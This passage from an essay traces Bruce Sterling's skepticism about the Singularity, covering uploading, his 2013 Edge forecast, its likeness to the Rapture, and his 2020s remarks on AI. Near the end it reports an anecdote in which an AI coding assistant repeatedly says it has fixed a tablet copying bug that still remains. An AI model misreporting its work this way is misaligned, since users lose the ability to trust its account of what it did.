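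Gubrud isn't persuaded, because failing to notice a change doesn't prove that someone survived it. A bomb could destroy a brain faster than its neurons can signal, and the victim wouldn't notice that either. He thinks words such as "pattern" and "process" are used as "soul" once was, to name something that supposedly moves from one body to another, when really someone has only made a copy. He adds that Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who would like to be uploaded, had reached much the same conclusion.

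Kurzweil himself has doubts about the gradual method. In *celebrating*, a page for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) reissued an essay in which he argues that replacing him slowly leaves a new Ray and no old one, just as copying him and killing the original would. Gradual replacement therefore "also means the end of me". He adds that ordinary metabolism replaces him all the time, so by the same reasoning he must be dying continually, and he leaves the puzzle unresolved.

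The argument's weak step is the claim that two procedures with the same result must do the same thing to the person. Someone who thinks survival depends on an unbroken process can reject that claim. Replacing a ship's planks during a long voyage is different from building a second ship and burning the first, even if the resulting ships are identical. Gubrud, who says that a person is a single body, continuous from birth to death despite the turnover of atoms, also needs to explain why slowly replacing protein with silicon would break that continuity when replacing old protein with new doesn't.

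The Singularity doesn't depend on which of them is right. An upload that merely thought it was Kurzweil could still do research at a million times his speed, which is enough for Good's and Vinge's arguments. The copy problem matters to people who hope to live forever.

Sterling never took up the question of personal identity in his remarks on the Singularity. In his answer for Edge, he dismisses uploading with one sentence of ridicule, putting "minds on nonbiological substrates" in scare quotes and saying that modern wireless devices and cloud computing are something entirely different.

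As Shaviro paraphrases *Tomorrow Now*, Sterling thinks that anyone who expects to download a mind into silicon has misunderstood computing. Computers perform specific functions, so he expects people to absorb them as extensions of themselves, and he doesn't think machines that useful will replace their users. In an interview with Next Nature Network (2015), a Dutch organization concerned with technology and nature, he said that humans and machines will not converge because "the ambition is basically metaphysical". He predicted that the goal would recede "like a heat mirage" and that actual products and services would take its place.

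In these passages Sterling discusses what computers are for and doesn't ask whether a copy would be the same person. The passages are also not a reply to *The Singularity Is Near*, since *Tomorrow Now* came out before that book and the Edge answer doesn't mention it.

Sterling's prediction about products is good but limited. Kurzweil's own examples of machines in the brain, implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease, are the sort of product Sterling expects. The implants are consistent with both views, since Kurzweil sees them as the first steps toward a merger with machines and Sterling thinks there will only ever be more products.

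### The 2013 answer as a forecast

Sterling's claims about the commercial prospects of a Singularity have held up worst. He told Edge in January 2013 that a Singularity "has no business model", that no major power group wanted one, and that Google wouldn't pay for one because it was a "firmly commercial enterprise".

Critics objected within days. On 19 January, George Dvorsky (2013) replied in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* that there was most certainly a business model. He cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to real question answering would be worth roughly a trillion dollars. He added that the Pentagon would never let another country get a head start, and that scientists would keep working on the problem because it was unsolved. He also quoted Drum, who was "genuinely stonkered" by Sterling's answer. Drum thought that true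 AI might prove technically impossible, but that a lack of interest or of ways to make money from it would not stop people from building it.

As Drum also said, a Singularity would grow out of ordinary AI without anyone writing a business plan for it. Each company needs only a reason to build a slightly better machine than its rivals, which is why Vinge thought nobody could stop the process. Sterling's argument would therefore still fail if he answered, correctly, that companies sell AI and not the end of the human era.

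Large companies now say openly that they want superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim for it, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. In January 2014, a year after Sterling reassured Edge's readers about Google, the company bought DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build general AI.

Customers also pay OpenAI billions of dollars a year, though the company has run at a large loss and has yet to show that it can make a profit. Even so, Sterling's claim that "nobody who matters sees any reason" to create a Singularity was doubtful when he wrote it and is now false.

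Dvorsky also made mistakes. He accused Sterling of wrongly assuming the Singularity would come from attempts to build self-aware machines modeled on the brain. That's a little unfair, since Vinge's first route to the Singularity was a computer that is "awake" and Kurzweil planned to get the software from the brain. Dvorsky instead expected "highly specialized" systems such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose and write essays, computer programs and proofs.

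Sterling was nearly right about hardware. He said it wasn't on "any exponential runway beyond all hope of control". Hardware was still improving exponentially in 2013, but Kurzweil's figures show no runaway. Sterling missed how far developers could get by linking huge numbers of chips, a method he had himself described in 1994. He also treated the cloud as an alternative to thinking machines, but AI models now run in its data centers.

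Sterling's claim that machines were no closer to being "self-aware" than in the 1960s is much harder to judge. If self-awareness is a skill, such as describing one's own reasoning, then engineers can test for it, and machines have improved greatly since the 1960s. If it means having an inner life, there is no agreed test. Kurzweil concedes that any detector of consciousness would have philosophical assumptions built into it. He predicts only that people will come to accept machines as conscious, which he calls a political and psychological forecast. Without an agreed test, neither Sterling nor his critics can establish whether machines have come any closer to having an inner life.

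Sterling's broadest claim was that "All the symptoms are absent." In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. No computer could have come close when Sterling wrote, so this surely counts as a symptom, though it doesn't show that the models surpass people at every intellectual task.

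A runaway would also require AI to speed up the development of better AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, measured the length of tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The length of tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and progress may have been faster in 2024. The trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI itself.

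The hyperbola in the table would produce a rising growth rate, while the exponential and the logistic would not. But Kurzweil's handovers would also raise the growth rate temporarily, whenever a new technology entered its steep phase. One fast year isn't enough to tell a hyperbola from a handover. To do that, METR or another group would have to find the pace rising repeatedly and trace the rise to AI's own work on AI.

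## Belief in the Singularity as a religion of the end times

Sterling also complains that people who believe in the Singularity are waiting for the end of the world much as some Christians do, and his answer for Edge is full of religious language. He calls Kurzweil the idea's "chief evangelist". He says that no "AI Rapture" is lurking anywhere and that Google won't finance an "eschatological cataclysm" (eschatology is the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world). He credits "Be not afraid" to a pope, presumably John Paul II, who made the phrase famous in 1978. He ends by ranking the danger with a landing of Martian tripods, the war machines in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

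Google had already spent a little money on the idea. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the elite geeks version of the Rapture* quotes a news report that Larry Page, one of the company's founders, helped set up Singularity University in 2008, and that Google gave it more than $250,000. Believers in the Singularity clearly had supporters inside the company.

### How close the likeness is

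Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world that saves the faithful. The Rapture is a Protestant version, which the preacher John Darby began teaching in the 1830s. In this version, Christ will carry believers away in immortal bodies and leave everyone else behind.

Vinge called the creation of superhuman intelligence "imminent" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, so his Singularity is both soon and total. But he doesn't promise salvation. Unlike most prophets, he asks in his abstract whether such progress can be avoided and, if it can't, whether people can guide events so that they survive.

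Kurzweil fits the definition better. Silicon Valley Watcher quotes him as saying, "We will transcend all of the limitations of our biology", and reports that he plans to live for centuries and bring dead people back to life, including his father. He will be 97 in 2045 and might well live that long. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly has said that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die.

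Still, people wouldn't have to believe in Kurzweil's Singularity to benefit from it. If tiny robots in the blood could cure cancer, they would also cure it in skeptics. The closest equivalent to a religion's chosen people would be those who could afford the treatment first, and Kurzweil expects its price to fall quickly.

The best-known transhumanist group in the 1990s was the Extropians, who combined hopes of immortality with a dislike of government. Red Herring (1999), a magazine about the technology business, reported that they expected life to become very strange by the 2030s and jokingly called this "the technorapture". Other transhumanists wanted better medicine and longer lives but set no date for a general transformation, which makes them reformers more than millenarians.

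In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English, Stephens (2015) calls Kurzweil the "grand messianic figure" of the movement, though he notes that most enthusiasts consider themselves secular. He also finds the same pattern in Hegel's philosophy of history and in Marxism, which weakens the comparison with religion. If every theory in which history heads toward a final state resembles a religion, then many theories do, and the resemblance reveals little about any one of them.

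### Five reactions and an old joke

In his 2004 talk, Sterling sorted people's reactions to the Singularity into five kinds:

1. Most people don't know about it and don't care.
2. Transhumanists look forward to becoming superhuman.
3. Passive believers wait for it to happen to them. Sterling called this "the Rapture of the Nerds".
4. Frightened people expect an apocalypse. Sterling thought their numbers were dwindling, because they were too fashionable to stay scared of the same apocalypse for long.
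5. A resistance wants to give up selected technologies. Sterling called its members "Bill Joy killjoys", after the computer scientist who urged relinquishment in *Wired* in 2000.

Vinge doesn't belong in any of these groups. He expected the Singularity and dreaded it, but he didn't panic, and he thought relinquishment was hopeless. Kurzweil belongs with the transhumanists and is too active to count as passive. Only the passive believers and the frightened sound much like a sect, so Sterling's charge applies better to some of Vinge's and Kurzweil's readers than to the two men.

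Sterling's comparison with virus writers makes most sense as a joke about passive believers. Someone who writes a computer virus releases one small program and lets it copy itself around the world. Sterling thought believers were likewise "mesmerized by the autocatalyzing cascade effect", meaning a process that speeds itself up. He had them expect to go to heaven for being the first to buy the gadgets: "It's bound to happen to us because we are EARLY ADAPTERS."

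Sterling didn't coin "Rapture of the Nerds". *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi 1999), a review of Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), quotes almost the same phrase from the novel's heroine, who uses it to mock people who have left their bodies behind. MacLeod may not have coined it either. In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (Doctorow and Stross 2012), an online discussion of their novel of the same name, Charles Stross told a reader that MacLeod said he had picked the phrase up elsewhere. Stross also called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and thought uploading to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool".

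Some of the joke's targets took it well. The economist Robin Hanson told the Extropians' mailing list that "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book", but that he found it interesting to see what their worst crimes were in MacLeod's eyes (Hanson 2000, *MacLeod's Cassini Division*). The nerds in the novel turn out to be right, since they do upload themselves and become superhuman despite the heroine's mockery.

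### Does the likeness count against the belief?

People may believe in the Singularity because it resembles a religion. That wouldn't show that they are wrong, because people can believe a true thing for bad reasons.

Religious talk about the Singularity is only weak evidence against it. Suppose there would be a 95 percent chance of such talk if no Singularity were coming. If one were coming, the chance would probbe nearly as high, say 90 percent, since a machine that could outthink everybody and perhaps abolish death would remind people of God anyway. Hearing such talk should then multiply the odds of a Singularity by 90/95, which lowers them by about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but the effect would be large only if a real superhuman machine would inspire much less religious talk than an imaginary one.

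The likeness to religion matters more where a forecast depends on judgment. If Kurzweil's wish to see his father again influenced his guess about how much computation it takes to overturn society, others should trust that guess less. The concern applies less to his figures for the price of computing, because anyone can check them.

A record of failed prophecies is better evidence than a resemblance to religion, because it concerns accuracy. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets today's fears of superintelligence beside a list of dates on which people expected the world to end. According to Stephens, the historian Henry Adams worked out a formula early in the twentieth century for the acceleration of progress, based on the amount of coal that society burned, and arrived at 2025, a date that would suit the list. Such failures are a good reason to distrust exact dates but a weaker reason to dismiss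 the danger of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

The novelist Rudy Rucker, an old colleague of Sterling's from cyberpunk, objected to the joke that the Singularity is "the rapture for nerds". In io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he calls the phrase "a defensive move" that he thinks people use to dismiss posthumanists as maladjusted losers who want the world to change until they fit in. He attributes some of the hostility to a feeling that somebody is forcing the Singularity on people, and some to annoyance that a "middle-brow popularizer" like Kurzweil wrote a best-seller.

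Rucker may well be right about the mockers, but his argument has the same weakness as theirs, because it explains why people make the joke without showing whether the joke is fair. He had once mocked the Singularity too, but changed his mind after Stross's novel *Accelerando* showed him how many stories a writer could set after a Singularity. Sterling had praised the idea for much the same reason, though he did not believe it.

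Some transhumanists accept the comparison. The sociologist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, calls transhumanism a modern expression of ancient hopes. He argues that these hopes once had no outlet except religion and magical medicine, until the Enlightenment redirected them into science and politics. Hughes is a transhumanist himself and doesn't think this ancestry discredits the project. Medicine has a similar ancestry, and that doesn't make its treatments less effective.

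The other answer is to list the differences, as Wikipedia's entry on believers in the Singularity did in 2012. It said that they rely on evidence, expect a natural event that people will cause, admit that the outcome is uncertain, and foresee no privileges for insiders and no revenge on unbelievers. Vinge admits uncertainty much more than Kurzweil does, and Sterling's early adopters clearly do expect privileges. The claim about evidence is the important one, because Good and Vinge, unlike Darby, proposed a mechanism, machines that design better machines, which other people can examine and perhaps refute.

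### Sterling's sympathy with the resistance

According to Brand's summary of the 2004 talk, Sterling treated the acceleration of technology both as a fantasy to tear apart and as "a genuine threat worth alleviating". He felt closest to the resistance, one of his five groups, and said, "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about."

The summary doesn't explain the remark, but Sterling probably meant that companies might break thinking into steps that machines perform and owners control, as factories did with weaving. That could happen without a superhuman machine, so he could worry about it while dismissing the Singularity.

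Sterling then suggested three ways a society might stop a runaway technology. The gentlest was to get scientists to admire restraint instead of the most dangerous new discovery, and he proposed a "Relinquishment Nobel" to honor it. Vinge's argument about competition applies here, because a prize wouldn't restrain a government or company that doesn't want it. The actual Nobel committees have instead honored work on AI, including in 2024, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the chemistry prize for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

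Another way was to ruin the prestige of science by commercializing it, until scientists became mercenaries, "put-upon Dilberts and top-secret mandarins". Sterling conceded that this would still be dangerous. Something like it has happened in AI, where many leading researchers now work for companies and keep their methods secret. But the money drew more people into the field and sped up progress.

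The last was repression after a disaster. If a Singularity technology leveled a few cities, Sterling said, the world might accept a global government that watched everybody and locked up suspect scientists. He acted out the interrogation, saying, "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." He added that benevolent private organizations might do the job less fiercely. This is the most politically plausible of the three, since frightened governments do give themselves new powers. But it works only if the first disaster is small enough to survive, and Vinge feared one too large to survive.

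Sterling ended the talk with a different objection to end-times thinking, which would hold even if the Singularity were real. He said, "The loss of the future is becoming acute." He was speaking less than three years after the attacks of September 11, and he thought the most effective political actors on the planet were people who wanted to blow themselves up to avoid facing another day. Other people, he said, needed some idea of what comes next and the knowledge that more would happen after that. He described the future as "a process not a destination", and as a verb, not a noun.

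The idea that the future is a process assumes too much as a forecast, because human history could end. It works better as advice, because people who expect everything to be settled in 2045, for good or ill, have little reason to maintain water pipes before then.

### From the Rapture to Mardi Gras

Sterling became less dismissive of the threat from superintelligent machines, which he had put on a level with Martians in 2013. (Roughly) Daily's *It is forbidden to kill* posted part of his essay "Artificial Morality" in February 2020. In it, he wrote that only AI enthusiasts would think of making godlike machines much smarter than people, but "I take that weird threat seriously." He reasoned that physicists had found a way to wipe out the planet in the 1940s, so there were probably others.

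The believers Sterling described had also changed. In 2004 they were waiting for the curve to go up, but now they were building the machines. He called them "visionary zealots" and complained that they hid their motives: "Nobody does AI for our moral betterment; everybody does it to feel transcendent." This is too sweeping, since many people do AI for the salary. But zealots are more worrying when they build things than when they only wait, and their involvement undermines his 2013 claim that nobody who mattered wanted a Singularity.

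Sterling's longest comment on the boom that followed ChatGPT was the essay *It's Here!* (Newsweek, 2023). He wrote that he had seen many computer crazes, but "this one is sheer Mardi Gras", with Lent and its remorse to follow. The line printed above his text is a prediction of disillusionment, "mature regret" and new monsters. His comparison was still Christian, but he had replaced the Rapture, which happens once and ends history, with Mardi Gras, which comes every year.

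In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Sterling says that mobs of volunteers are building AI in the open "at fantastic speed" and that nobody in such a crowd feels responsible for the outcome. He was right about the volunteers but gave them too much credit, because the strongest model that summer, OpenAI's GPT-4, was a closed commercial product.

Most of the essay is about AI folklore, including monsters such as Roko's Basilisk, which Sterling describes as a future AI that travels through time to kill anyone who hinders its creation. He misstates the original story, which a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. In that version, the AI stays in its own time and punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. That punishment is very close to the revenge on unbelievers that Wikipedia's list had ruled out, though few people ever took the Basilisk seriously.

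Another monster is the Masked Shoggoth, a cartoon that shows a language model as a friendly mask worn by a tentacled creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Sterling thought the cartoon shrewd. *Folk stories are never facts* (2023) says that even the programmers can't understand the raw network, so the way to make money is to give it a cute mask. Sterling compared the mask to a wooden horse's head on the front of an early car. People eventually take off the head and see the car, and later they stop noticing the car and see the traffic jams and deaths.

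Sterling handles belief more carefully here than he did in 2013. He says that folk stories are never facts but that people need them to learn how to feel about something new. This explains the stories without claiming to refute the fears behind them. He also had to give up his 2004 prediction that frightened people would move on to another apocalypse. He wrote that millions of people were now eager to listen if an AI expert such as Geoffrey Hinton or Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed misgivings.

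Every January, Sterling discusses the state of the world online with the writer Jon Lebkowsky. In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2025), he took up "slop", the popular term for worthless AI output. He had never expected people to regard the products of advanced AI as brainless goo. But he didn't blame the technology, because Hassabis had won a Nobel Prize for AI work that wasn't slop, and machine translation makes mistakes without turning a text into mush. "Slop has commercial origins, it's a business practice," he wrote, and the worst of it is made to attract the programs that index the web. This was the unabsorbed glut he had described in earlier talks, now produced for commercial reasons. It also fit his old view that people soon find even astonishing things banal.

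On 12 January 2026, in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026), Sterling reported that professionals whose judgment he respected were saying "I have godlike powers now" about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. It reminded him of an acid test, one of the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey held in the 1960s. He said he wouldn't believe that the acid was godlike, but "I'm ready to believe that it's like acid."

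Sterling had used LSD as one of his precedents for the Singularity in 2004, but the comparison fits Claude Code less well. Someone who feels like a god on LSD has nothing to show for it the next day, while a programmer has a program that can be tested by running it. A few hours earlier, another participant, Brian Slesinsky, had described a more ordinary experience. His AI assistant repeatedly said it had fixed a problem with copying text on a tablet, and he kept replying that the problem was still there, until eventually the copying worked.

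Slesinsky also noticed that the assistants come back for more work so quickly that "you end up working at their pace, not yours". Factory workers used to say the same of the assembly line. This small example is the clearest sign in these conversations of the industrialized thinking that Sterling worried about in 2004.

Sterling made his largest concession on 14 January. He wrote that he had expected a future with fewer and fewer people, but had not anticipated at all that it would be full of "people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could talk, see, translate and make jokes. He called them a kind of "people-putty" for filling the cracks in a society where nobody is born next door. Two days later, while discussing the state of publishing with Lebkowsky in the same conversation, he admitted that a language model could produce quite a good parody of Bruce Sterling. In 2006 he had said that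 computers don't think or know things. Calling language models parrots preserves some of that view, but he no longer describes computers as machines for sorting and linking.

Sterling has not come to believe in the Singularity. He wrote that the trend was so strange it felt like "a collective hallucination", and that people might wake up one year to find they had been in Centralia all along. Centralia is a Pennsylvania town that emptied out because of a coal fire that has burned under it since the 1960s. Sterling had just been reading that it was now mostly weeds turning into forest, and remarked that "there's no there there", the same words he had used about the Singularity in 2013. A few minutes later he recommended a list of predictions for 2026, saying he had read such lists with close interest for decades and had never believed one.
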